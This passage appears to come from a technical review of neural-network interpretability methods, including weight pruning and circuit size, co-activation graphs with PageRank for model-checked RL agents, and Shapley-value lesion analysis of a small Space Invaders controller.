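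For individual sentences, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to its prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons gave "eat" nearly the same probability as the full model did. The researchers used zero ablation, which is less disruptive here than in most networks because nearly all of these neurons are at zero most of the time. However, a circuit for one sentence has to account for much less than a circuit for a whole task.

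Even ordinary language models can have fairly compact circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. A weight graph would not reveal circuits like these, because their neurons have as many connections as the others.

Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the advantage of sparse weights is certainty. If a weight is zero, there is no interaction to explain away, whereas in a dense model a researcher has to decide which of the many small connections are safe to ignore. For the same reason, the missing connections in the grid agents were better evidence than the existing ones.

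### Pruning a finished vision model

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so deleting weights from a finished model would be a convenient alternative if it had the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on two vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In most of the tests, Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights with a method called Wanda, which deletes those with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. Zhang then briefly trained the pruned models to regain accuracy.

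Pruning did make the wiring more modular. Zhang split each MLP's weight graph into 12 groups and measured how far its normalised cut fell below that of shuffled copies. This "modularity gap" rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. The gap is small when divided by the 12 groups. The share of connection weight leaving an average group was about 2 percentage points below the shuffled level before pruning and about 9 points below it at 90% sparsity. Most of the added structure at 70% came from which weights were missing, not from how the surviving weights were arranged.

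To see whether the decisions became simpler as well, Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's decision about whether a photograph belonged to that class. Several precautions kept the comparison fair:

- **A dense control.** Retraining changes a model even if nobody prunes it. Zhang therefore gave a dense model the same extra training. For example, the neurons that mattered most for a class became worse at distinguishing it after pruning and retraining, but they became even worse after retraining alone.
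- **The model's own decisions.** The circuits had to match what the model decided, including its mistakes. When Zhang trained circuits on labels instead, they could learn a rule the model didn't have, such as assigning photographs of one class to an unrelated one. They did this with 93% accuracy, much like the circuits for the nonsense pronouns.
- **No amplification.** The normalisation steps could not enlarge signals beyond their scale in the full model.
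- **Matched fidelity.** A circuit can be smaller simply because it reproduces the model less well. For each class, Zhang found the lowest fidelity that any model's circuit had reached, then trimmed every other circuit to the smallest size that still reached it.

Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here $A$ is the share of images on which the circuit and the model agree, and $C$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a model identifies an alligator in 20 of 100 photographs. A circuit that never identifies one agrees with the model on the other 80, so $A$ and $C$ are both 0.8 and $\kappa$ is zero. Correcting for chance matters because the most heavily pruned models rarely recognise some classes, which makes their outputs easy to match by accident.

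The table shows the results for Wanda pruning followed by training on labelled images. The last two columns give the average circuit's share of the model's nodes and of the weights left after pruning.

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Share of nodes | Share of surviving weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% pruned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 24.9% |

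The wiring became more modular, but the circuits did not shrink. They also shared at least as many nodes with one another, relative to their size, so the decisions about different classes did not become more separate. A circuit containing 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes has about 11,000, far too many to follow by hand.

The evidence that pruning makes circuits slightly larger is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't make them smaller. Ablation of any kind badly damages the performance of pruned models. When a random 10% of nodes were fixed at their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. Pruned models may therefore need larger circuits just to withstand the ablation. When Zhang replaced the removed nodes' activity with their activity on other images, one 70% pruned model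 still had larger circuits than the dense model, but its 90% pruned counterpart no longer clearly did.

The precautions also affected the comparison. Without the limit on amplification, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense ones, though the difference could have been due to chance. When the search processed all the photographs of one class before the others, the circuits in one 90% pruned model were 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense ones. When the photographs were shuffled, the difference was only 1.5 points.

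### Putting the weights back

If a circuit contains what a model needs to recognise a class, removing weights from the model should reduce accuracy on that class mainly through the weights lost inside the circuit. Zhang tested this by removing 70% of the weights without retraining, then restoring a small set of them. Accuracy on the American alligator class fell from 92% to 48% after the removal, and restoring weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

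Across all 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured as the drop in the class's log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. In a stricter comparison, Zhang matched the restored weights by layer and by how close they came to surviving pruning. The circuit's own weights then undid 94% of the damage, while weights from outside it undid 8%.

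This is strong evidence that the circuits are real, and it doesn't depend on the search reproducing the model's behaviour with most nodes ablated. It applies only to the dense model's circuits, because Zhang didn't run the same test on circuits from the pruned models.

The test also shows that a circuit can be meaningful without being simple. A circuit with thousands of nodes can contain what a class depends on without giving people a usable explanation.

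### Fewer edges or fewer nodes

Zhang's pruned circuits look simpler by weight count only because the whole model has fewer weights. They have about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, and a model with 30% of its weights left should have about a third as many in any group of nodes. The circuits do not contain a smaller share of the remaining weights.

The same caution applies to the 16-fold figure from OpenAI, which counts edges and so can't show whether the model uses fewer nodes for a task. If each of 20 nodes connects to each of 20 others, a dense model has 400 edges between them. If only one in 16 of those weights is nonzero, 25 edges remain, but the circuit still has 40 nodes. Fewer edges do make each node easier to understand, since a neuron with three inputs is easier to describe than one with 300.

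In the replication, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense model for both pronoun tasks, but only two of them needed fewer for deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark. So sparse training probably reduces the number of nodes as well as edges, but less consistently than the edge count suggests. These counts also come from the pruning method that the replication called into question.

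### Sparse from the start, or pruned later

Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around a limit on connections if the limit applies during training, whereas pruning only removes weights after training has organised the computation. The image classifiers that Golechha and colleagues trained to form clusters fit this explanation, because they also had smaller circuits. But the experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether it is right. Gao and colleagues studied simple choices in Python code with as few as 0.1% of the weights left, while Zhang studied whole classes of photographs with at least 10% left.

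The two approaches are also more similar than they sound. Gao and colleagues started from a dense network too, and gradually removed weights as it learned. Their networks then trained for half of the run at the final limit on the number of weights, and deleted weights could return. Zhang's models trained for only two passes through the images after pruning, and their deleted weights stayed at zero. More training after pruning might have produced simpler circuits. Zhang proposes training the same vision model with sparse weights from the beginning, which would be the most direct test.

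*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) simplifies a trained dense language model without deleting its connections, by rewriting its weights as combinations of sparse parts. According to Zhang, this gives smaller circuits at matched fidelity. The method creates new units to describe the computation, while pruning keeps the original neurons and any mixture of roles they had.

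For policy networks, it therefore matters when sparsity is imposed. Soligo and colleagues penalised connections throughout training and deleted the negligible ones at the end, so their grid agents could learn under that constraint. Pruning an agent after it has learned its task may produce an equally tidy wiring diagram without making the computation any simpler.

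## Graphs of correlated activity in safety-checked agents

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built graphs from neurons' activity instead of their weights, because a wiring diagram doesn't show which neurons an agent uses in the situations it meets. They trained one agent to drive a taxi and another to control a cleaning robot, recorded each agent's neurons in sets of situations, and linked neurons whose activity rose and fell together. They chose these situations with a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in a system with known rules.

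### Listing the states an agent can reach

A model checker needs a formal description of the environment, including its states, the available actions and the probability of each outcome. The full list of states is often too long to process. Gross and Spieker's tool, COOL-MC, lists only the states that the trained agent can reach. It starts in the initial state, runs the policy network to get an action, and adds the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. This works because the agents have no memory, so the same state always produces the same action.

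*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) shows the calculation with a toy example. In the first state, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. From the second state, A leads to survival with probability 0.8. If the agent always chooses A, the patient survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Treatment B often leads straight to death, but the tool never explores it for this agent.

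One question about the taxi was whether the agent finishes two jobs with probability 1. Gross and Spieker use the states relevant to the answer as the dataset and label them in one of two ways. They can give the whole set one label, such as "finishes two jobs", and compare that set with the set for another property. Or they can label each state separately, for example as critical or non-critical.

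"Safety-verified" means the probability of an unsafe outcome is known, not that it is low. For example, one property checked for the cleaning robot was that it runs out of energy with probability 0.6.

### From correlations to a graph

Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) developed these co-activation graphs for image classifiers in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*. They ran images through a network, recorded every neuron's activity, and used the correlation between each pair of neurons as the strength of the edge connecting them. They dropped edges below 0.3, because otherwise nearly every neuron would connect to every other. Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) extended the method to transformers that classify text in *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*.

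These graphs avoid several problems with weight graphs. A ReLU neuron that never activates has no correlation with anything, however large its weights. Multiplying a neuron's activity by ten doesn't change its correlations, so the rescaling that distorted modularity Q has no effect here. An activity graph can also link a neuron in the first hidden layer directly to one in the fourth, or to an output, even though no single weight connects them.

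Gross and Spieker used the Louvain algorithm to divide their graphs into communities, groups of neurons whose activities tend to vary together over the chosen states. Neurons in the same community need not be connected to each other and may be in different layers.

Negative correlations are a problem because Louvain and the usual measures of a neuron's importance assume positive edges. Horta and colleagues kept only the positive correlations. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), which studies language models, keeps both kinds and uses a community-detection method designed for signed graphs. Gross and Spieker's formulas use the correlations directly as edge strengths and don't specify how to treat negative values.

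### PageRank as a score for neurons

To rank neurons, Gross and Spieker used PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. For neuron $i$ in a graph of $N$ neurons, the score is

$$PR_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{D_j}\,PR_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $D_j$ is the total strength of all edges at $j$. Each neuron thus divides its score among its neighbours in proportion to edge strength. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85, and the first term gives every neuron a small equal share.

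On the web, a page with one link from an important site can outrank a page with many links from obscure ones. This matters much less in a co-activation graph, where edges have no direction. Suppose each neuron $j$ starts with a score of $D_j/T$, its share of all edge strength, where $T$ is the sum of all the $D_j$. Neuron $i$ then receives $A_{ij}/T$ from each neighbour $j$, and these add up to $D_i/T$, the score it started with. The equal share that PageRank also gives every neuron changes these scores only slightly. Grolmusz (2012), in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs*, proves that PageRank exactly matches each node's share of edges only when every node has the same number of edges. But Avrachenkov, Kadavankandy and colleagues (2015), in *PageRank in Undirected Random Graphs*, show that in many large random graphs, PageRank approaches a simple mixture of the equal share and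 the node's share of edges.

A neuron's PageRank therefore roughly measures how strongly it correlates with the rest of the network. A neuron that copies a widely shared signal will score highly even if nothing depends on it, while the only neuron that detects a rare emergency may score poorly, although the agent would fail without it.

### The taxi and the cleaning robot

The taxi must collect passengers and deliver them without running out of fuel. On most steps, it loses 21 points plus the distance to its next stop. The first passenger's starting point and destination are fixed, while those of later passengers are drawn at random from four locations. Gross and Spieker trained both agents with deep Q-learning, in which the network predicts the total future reward of each action and the agent takes the one with the highest prediction. The robot's network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons.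 Gross and Spieker's plots for the taxi also show four hidden layers, with neurons numbered up to about 500.

A state counted as critical if the highest and lowest predictions differed by at least 100. This definition is loose because one disastrous action can create a large gap even when the agent has several equally good alternatives.

| Taxi states | Number of states | Q | Layer of top-ranked neuron | Top-ranked inputs |
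|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing one job | 12 | 0.29 | 1 | Fuel, destination (horizontal), jobs completed |
| Finishing two jobs | 206 | 0.25 | 3 | Destination, jobs completed |
| Critical (of the 206) | 22 | 0.25 | 4 | Destination, passenger on board |
| Non-critical (of the 206) | 184 | 0.23 | 3 | Destination, taxi's horizontal position |

The communities for one job and two jobs overlapped by about 97%, and those for critical and non-critical states by about 93%. Gross and Spieker conclude that largely the same regions of the network process both sets of states. For the robot, they compared running out of energy with switching rooms wrongly. Q was 0.37 for the first and 0.35 for the second, the communities overlapped by 95%, and the inputs ranked in the same order.

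The differences in Q are hard to interpret because the smaller set of taxi states had the higher Q both times. Two unrelated quantities have a correlation above 0.3 about one time in six with 12 data points, but almost never with 206. The model checker found every relevant state, so the 12 aren't a sample, but neurons' activity can still correlate by coincidence across so few states. Gross and Spieker could check this by repeatedly drawing 12 of the 206 states at random and calculating Q each time.

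Q is also less suited to correlations because its baseline assumes that edges are independent. If two neurons each correlate at 0.9 with a third, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. According to *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018), ordinary community detection gives biased results on such data. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes an example from the biological clock of mice, where the neurons share a strong common rhythm. Ordinary modularity missed two groups of neurons with opposing activity, but a baseline designed for correlations revealed them. A taxi's steadily falling fuel could create a similar common trend in an agent's neurons.

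The neuron rankings are also fragile. On a scale where the top neuron scores 1, the top 50 neurons all score roughly 0.8 or more, so a small change could put a different neuron, in a different layer, at the top. Gross and Spieker found that the second hidden layer was the most relevant on average and suggest that most of the decision is complete by then. But a middle layer would tend to score well anyway, because it resembles the layers both before and after it.

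### Removing the top-ranked inputs

The best evidence in the study comes from an intervention in which Gross and Spieker cut the connections from the top-ranked inputs and ran the model checker again. Without the destination and the number of completed jobs, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. They infer that the taxi was choosing one of the four destinations at random. But the policy is deterministic, so it more likely treated all the passengers alike and was right for one in four.

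For the first job, they removed fuel, horizontal destination and completed jobs, and the probability of finishing fell to zero. This doesn't confirm that all three inputs matter:

- **Completed jobs.** This number is zero throughout the first job. If the network receives the raw count, the input sends no signal during that time, and cutting it changes nothing.
- **Destination.** The first destination never varies, so this input works like a bias, as the paddle's horizontal position may have done in Pong.
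- **Fuel.** In the two-job test, the taxi still succeeded a quarter of the time without the destination and completed jobs, so it must have finished its first job at least that often. Fuel is therefore probably the input whose removal stopped it.

Fuel presumably falls with every move, so on a route that never changes the agent could use it to track how many moves it has made. A ranking doesn't show whether the agent is doing this or trying to avoid running out. Gross and Spieker also don't report what happens when they remove low-ranked inputs, which might do just as much damage.

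They acknowledge that the full method works only for agents without memory, in environments that have a formal model small enough for the model checker. Without a formal model, researchers could still collect states by running the agent.

Later studies with the same tool test the inputs directly, without a graph. Gross trained an agent on a model of sepsis treatment built from about 17,000 patient records, and found that it relied mostly on earlier doses rather than on the patient's changing condition. *COOL-MC* (2026), on bridge maintenance, calculates a 3.55% probability of bridge failure under the trained policy. It suggests that a small formal model is enough to debug a policy trained in a much larger environment. That may be a good way to find faults, but the exact probabilities apply only to the small model.

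### The same weights can give different graphs

Each comparison in the taxi experiments used the same network with the same weights, so any difference between the graphs came from the states. A simple example shows how large such a difference can be. Suppose an agent walks to a goal at (0,0), and two of its neurons merely copy its horizontal and vertical coordinates.

| Path | Positions visited before the goal | Correlation between the two neurons |
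|---|---|---|
| Alternates between axes | (3,3), (2,3), (2,2), (1,2), (1,1), (0,1) | 0.85 |
| Finishes the horizontal axis first | (3,3), (2,3), (1,3), (0,3), (0,2), (0,1) | 0.57 |

Over all 16 cells of a four-by-four grid, the correlation would be zero. The neurons do the same thing in every case, and neither affects the other. Yet a graph that kept only correlations above 0.6 would link them for the first path but not for the second. Someone comparing the two graphs might conclude that the network combines the coordinates on one path and separates them on the other.

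If fuel and distance to the destination fall together, the activity of neurons that respond to them will also be correlated. This affects any measure based on activity, including the correlation alignment that Soligo and colleagues used to score their modules. A useful first check is to calculate how strongly the inputs correlate over the same states.

### Shared input is not influence

In a network without memory, every neuron's activity depends only on the current observation. Two neurons can therefore correlate perfectly because both respond to fuel, even if one drives the choice of action and the other has no effect. Conversely, a neuron that reverses another's effect in a few rare states can be decisive but correlate only weakly with it.

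A standard remedy is partial correlation, which measures how two neurons vary together after removing the linear effect of all the others. But *Introduction to correlation networks* notes that this needs at least as many data points as nodes, and the taxi's network has far more than 206 neurons for its 206 states. Removing only the effect of the ten or so input features would be feasible with 206 states, but hardly with 12.

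Lange and colleagues found a mismatch between groups based on responses to the input and groups based on effects on the output. Untrained networks already had this mismatch, and training reduced it only slightly, so learning a task doesn't by itself align the two kinds of group.

A network's activity can form groups even when its wiring doesn't. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* describes recurrent networks trained to separate their activity into two groups. Only about half of the 20 training runs also produced clearly modular weights.

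### Correlation modules that do a job

Activity modules can still have distinct functions. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 recurrent neurons to choose which of two noisy signals had the higher average. They grouped the neurons by correlation, again with the Louvain algorithm, and found four modules. Activity in two of them followed the difference between the signals.

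The researchers then cut each module's connections to the output. With the first module cut off, accuracy fell to nearly 0% when the first signal was the right answer but did not change when the second was. Cutting off the second module had the reverse effect. This double dissociation shows that the output depends on both modules, but not that the modules work out the answer. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy near 0% means the network almost always gave the other answer, as it would if the cut had only removed the support for one choice.

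In another experiment, Tanner and colleagues disabled recurrent neurons one at a time, recorded how each loss changed the network's later activity, and compared these changes between neurons. The more correlated two neurons' activity was, the more similar the effects of disabling them tended to be. The correlation between the two measures was 0.26 on the signal task and 0.59 on a task that required remembering a "go" or "no-go" cue. Correlated activity therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in this similarity on the first task and 35% on the second.

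The modules existed before training, when the weights were still random, because neurons with similar input weights receive similar signals. When the researchers fed in random noise, the similarity of two neurons' input weights predicted their correlation almost perfectly (0.99). In the trained network, after the recurrent connections had transformed the signals, the figure was still 0.51. Training can use the modules that shared input creates, but finding a module is no evidence that training has used it. Tanner and colleagues also leave open whether other networks could solve the same tasks equally well without modules.

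*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that, in networks that learned many tasks, disabling a cluster of neurons harmed some abilities and spared others. Gross and Spieker removed inputs but did not disable any community of hidden neurons, so the functions of the taxi agent's communities remain untested.

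## A 19-neuron Space Invaders player examined by lesions

Removing every part of an agent's network, one at a time, and seeing what goes wrong is more thorough than cutting off a few of its inputs. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (PLOS Computational Biology, 2022) with a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network has only 19 neurons and 51 connections, so it fits in one diagram. Even so, removing its parts one at a time gave a misleading picture of what they do.

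### A player made by evolution

In Space Invaders, the player moves along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compresses each frame into six numbers. The controller receives the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving. Its 19 neurons are these 12 inputs, one output for each of the six possible actions, and one other neuron. The inputs are labelled with negative numbers, such as −4, and the outputs are numbered from 0.

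Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved the controller with an algorithm called NEAT, rather than training it by gradient-based reinforcement learning like most of the agents described so far. NEAT runs a population of networks on the game, keeps the best 30%, and mixes and mutates them to produce the next generation. Mutations can add or remove neurons and connections as well as change weights. To favour sparse wiring, they made removing a connection slightly more likely than adding one. They ran the process 32 times and kept the best network.

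The 19-neuron network once scored 1,300 points, but its average was 337. Random play averages 148, a human player about 1,652, and one version of deep Q-learning 1,976. When the researchers fed the network random noise instead of the game, it still scored 175, so about half of its score didn't depend on what was on the screen. It still played well enough for the effects of lesions to show.

### Removing more does less damage

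Fakhar and Hilgetag removed a neuron by cutting all its connections. They measured the effect of each lesion over 8,192 games, with all other weights fixed so that the network could not relearn.

Removing inputs −1 and −9 hurt the agent's play more than removing any other neurons. Removing most of the other neurons, including neuron 0, had little effect. Among the connections, however, cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage and ruined the agent's play. This is puzzling, because removing neuron 0 cuts that same connection along with its ten others.

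The explanation is that neuron 0 is the output for "no action":

1. Input −4 drives neuron 0 up, which favours doing nothing.
2. The self-connection is negative, so it pushes neuron 0 back down. In the intact network, "no action" stays quiet and the agent keeps moving and shooting.
3. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes much more active. At first it still loses to neuron 4, which moves the agent right and fires. But neuron 4 depends on input −1, which tends to be low when input −4 is high. After about 150 time steps, neuron 4 falls behind and the agent freezes.
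4. If the connection from −4 to 0 is also missing, nothing drives neuron 0 up, and the agent plays normally again.

Removing neuron 0 cuts both connections, so it does no harm. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second injury restores a behaviour that the first disrupted. It is also called the Sprague effect, after a 1966 study of vision in cats.

Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing, which helps explain the puzzle. The intact agent rarely needs that action, so losing it does little harm. As with the grid agents' axis modules, disabling an output neuron can show more about which actions remain available than about how the agent chooses between them.

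The network's diagram doesn't quite fit this account, because it shows neuron 0 taking the maximum of its inputs instead of their sum. A negative input can lower a sum, but not a maximum set by a positive input. So either the suppression works less directly than this account suggests, or "maximum" is a loose description. The lesion results stand either way, but explaining them depends on the rule for combining inputs, which a drawing of only neurons and weights would leave out.

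### Sharing out the score

Fakhar and Hilgetag wanted a measure that accounts for combinations of lesions, so they used a method from *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004). The method is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

Imagine removing every part of the network and then putting the parts back one at a time, in some order. When part $i$ returns, the score changes by some amount. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

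$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that return before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are working.

Two imaginary networks, each with two parts, show why lesioning both parts together can have a different effect from lesioning each alone. In the first, each part is a backup for the other. In the second, one part pushes the agent towards freezing and the other prevents it, like the two connections to neuron 0.

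| | Two backups, A and B | Brake (A) and push (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both | 100 | 100 |
| Score with A only | 100 | 100 |
| Score with B only | 100 | 20 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 100 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 80 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 50 | 40 |
| Shapley value of B | 50 | −40 |

The brake and the push can return in only two orders. If the brake returns first, the score stays at 100, a change of 0. If the push returns first, the score drops to 20, and the brake then raises it by 80. The brake's average effect is 40.

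Single lesions would suggest that neither backup matters, although the agent can't play if both are removed. In the second network, single lesions would correctly show that the agent needs the brake, but they would also suggest that the push is irrelevant, even though the push is the only reason the agent needs the brake.

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares the parts of a network to the players in an orchestra. The other string players can cover for a missing violinist, but the music suffers if the whole string section leaves. The paper also notes that a Shapley value is limited because it is one number for the whole performance. It would not show, for instance, that the Space Invaders agent plays well for a while before it freezes.

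By definition, the Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact network's score and its score with every part removed. Fakhar and Hilgetag treat this total as 337 points, so a part with a value of 80 would account for about 23% of the agent's performance. That assumes a network with no working parts scores zero, which is doubtful because the network given noise scored 175 even though none of its connections had a notable Shapley value.

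### How the rankings changed

| Part | Removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Little effect | Highest of all neurons |
| Inputs −1 and −9 | Largest losses among neurons | Below neuron 0 |
| Input −4 | Little effect | Negative |
| Neuron 4 and input −5 | Score improves | Not negative |
| Connection 0 → 0 | Largest loss | Highest of all connections |
| Connection −4 → 0 | Little effect | The only large negative value |

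Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give "biased results". For the connections, the two methods disagree less than this suggests, since both rank the self-connection first. Single lesions missed the connection from −4, but whether this is a mistake depends on the question being asked. The intact agent plays equally well without that connection. The connection's negative value describes its effect in damaged networks that lack the brake.

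Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's high rank to its self-connection, but removing the neuron also removes the input that the self-connection has to counteract. Their mechanism therefore explains why the two connections matter better than it explains why the neuron ranks first.

The researchers also recorded how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activities. These changes were unrelated to the Shapley values, but lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more. That agreement made the single-lesion results look more trustworthy than they were. Both the score and the correlations were measured after removing one part at a time, so both could miss effects that appear only when several parts are removed together.

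### What the extra lesions cost

The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections, which can be lesioned in about 2.3 quadrillion combinations. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the connections, which required about 70,000 combinations of lesions. They ran 16 games with each combination, or more than a million games in total.

They also measured how pairs of connections interact, by comparing each pair's joint contribution with the sum of the two connections' separate contributions. The brake and the push had the strongest positive interaction, and many other pairs showed paradoxical effects. The number of such pairs is uncertain, because the estimates used only 100 orders and the researchers chose an arbitrary cutoff for a notable interaction.

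Simpler tests would have found this particular effect. There are only 1,275 pairs of connections, so a researcher could remove every pair. Removing the most important part first and then lesioning each of the others again would take even fewer tests. After the loss of the self-connection, this would take 50 more lesions, one of which would restore the agent's play.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this second approach to language models. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, three attention heads help complete a sentence with the right person's name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual lesions.

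Gong and colleagues look for such backups by comparing the effect of removing each head before and after the main heads are removed. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the undamaged model scored 0.67. A circuit can therefore describe an intact model well and still omit parts that matter under ablation.

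*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports a milder case in the same model, on a number-comparison task. Removing one MLP lowered the performance measure by 0.374, and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two separate drops (0.891).

### What a small drawing can hide

The Space Invaders network is very easy to draw for a policy network, and its diagram shows both connections to neuron 0. A reader who knew their signs and the meaning of each output might guess that one acts as a brake. But the agent eventually freezes because inputs −1 and −4 tend to move in opposite directions, and the diagram doesn't show this because it depends on the game. The inputs are also compressed features with no obvious meaning, so even with the full explanation, we don't know what on the screen triggers the freeze.

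Sharma and colleagues found that sparse weights can still produce dense routing. Similarly, *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks* reports that every node in one sparse network could affect the others, often through intermediate nodes.

Even a double dissociation can miss hidden roles because, as Fakhar and Hilgetag point out, it still relies on lesions made one at a time. It can show that removing each of two parts has a different effect, but it can't reveal a backup or a part that matters only because of another.

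Pairs like the brake and push may be less common in agents trained with a penalty on connections. Evolution left a harmful connection in place and added a second to cancel it. Under a penalty, deleting both would lower the training loss without making the agent play worse. Backups should be rarer for the same reason. But a brake that is useful in a few situations could remain despite the penalty, and lesions tested only in other situations would not reveal it.

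### A microprocessor and three balancing agents

Fakhar and Hilgetag were following up a well-known warning about lesions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip from early home computers, whose workings engineers understand completely. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

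These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that some games happen to need at startup, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". They also had the chip's complete wiring diagram. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several apparent types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't explain how the chip processes information.

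The comparison between a processor and a policy network is limited because a processor runs whatever program it receives, while a policy network does one job. Jonas and Kording say lesions would be more informative if the chip were repeating a single operation. Moving along one axis of a grid is closer to that than starting a video game is. They also doubt that lesions to larger pieces would be enough. Removing the whole graphics chip might show roughly where a function is located, but they consider this only the first step towards understanding it.

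Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, lesioned agents that had learned three control tasks by gradient-based reinforcement learning: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pole up from a cart and balancing it, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. Each policy network had hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons. They silenced 5% to 90% of a layer at a time, in blocks of neighbouring neurons. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) had already done something similar with simulated robots, and found that lesions barely affected the agents for one robot but had varying effects on those for another.

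Larger lesions did more damage on average, but the effects varied by task. The agent that only had to balance a pole generally tolerated losing up to half of its first layer, but small lesions in its second layer badly hurt its performance. The pendulum agent was much less sensitive to damage in its second layer. Some lesions raised the return, which Meyes and colleagues take as a sign that some neurons may have competing roles.

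They suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. This is weak evidence of localisation, because it compares agents trained on different tasks instead of different abilities of one agent. The blocks are also arbitrary, since the order of neurons in a layer has no meaning. Damaging a block therefore shows how well an agent tolerates the loss of a random group of neurons, but not what a cluster in its wiring does.

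Their smaller lesions show more about how the neurons work together. When the task was to swing up and balance a pole, removing most blocks of 20 first-layer neurons barely affected performance, but removing either of two particular blocks made the agent fail. In the undamaged agent, the activity of single neurons was only weakly related to its actions. But while the agent balanced the pole, the layer as a whole alternated between two states, one for each direction of movement. Meyes and colleagues conclude that the neurons contribute as a group, and warn that their results may not apply to other networks and tasks.

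### Would whole modules interact less?

One way to address these problems is to lesion modules instead of individual neurons. Soligo and colleagues say that high isolation allows "more independent module analysis". With a strong enough penalty, the modules in both of their obstacle tasks had no connections between them, so damage to one could not affect the other. An inhibitory neuron and the excitatory neuron it counteracts would probably also end up in the same module, since they connect to the same neuron.

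Modules would also make it practical to test every combination of lesions. An agent with two modules has only four versions to test, counting the intact one, and an agent with three has eight.

Modules with no connections between them can still interact through the choice of action. In the Space Invaders network, neurons 0 and 4 compete because the agent can take only one action at a time, and they would compete even if no path connected them. The task can also create an interaction. Suppose a grid agent with one module per axis always reaches the goal when intact, reaches it in 20% of episodes when one module is lesioned, and never reaches it when both are. Each single lesion lowers the success rate by 80 percentage points, and the double lesion lowers it by 100, far less than the sum of 160, even if the modules are completely separate. A fair test of whether modules are separate would therefore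 measure each module's action scores as well as the return.

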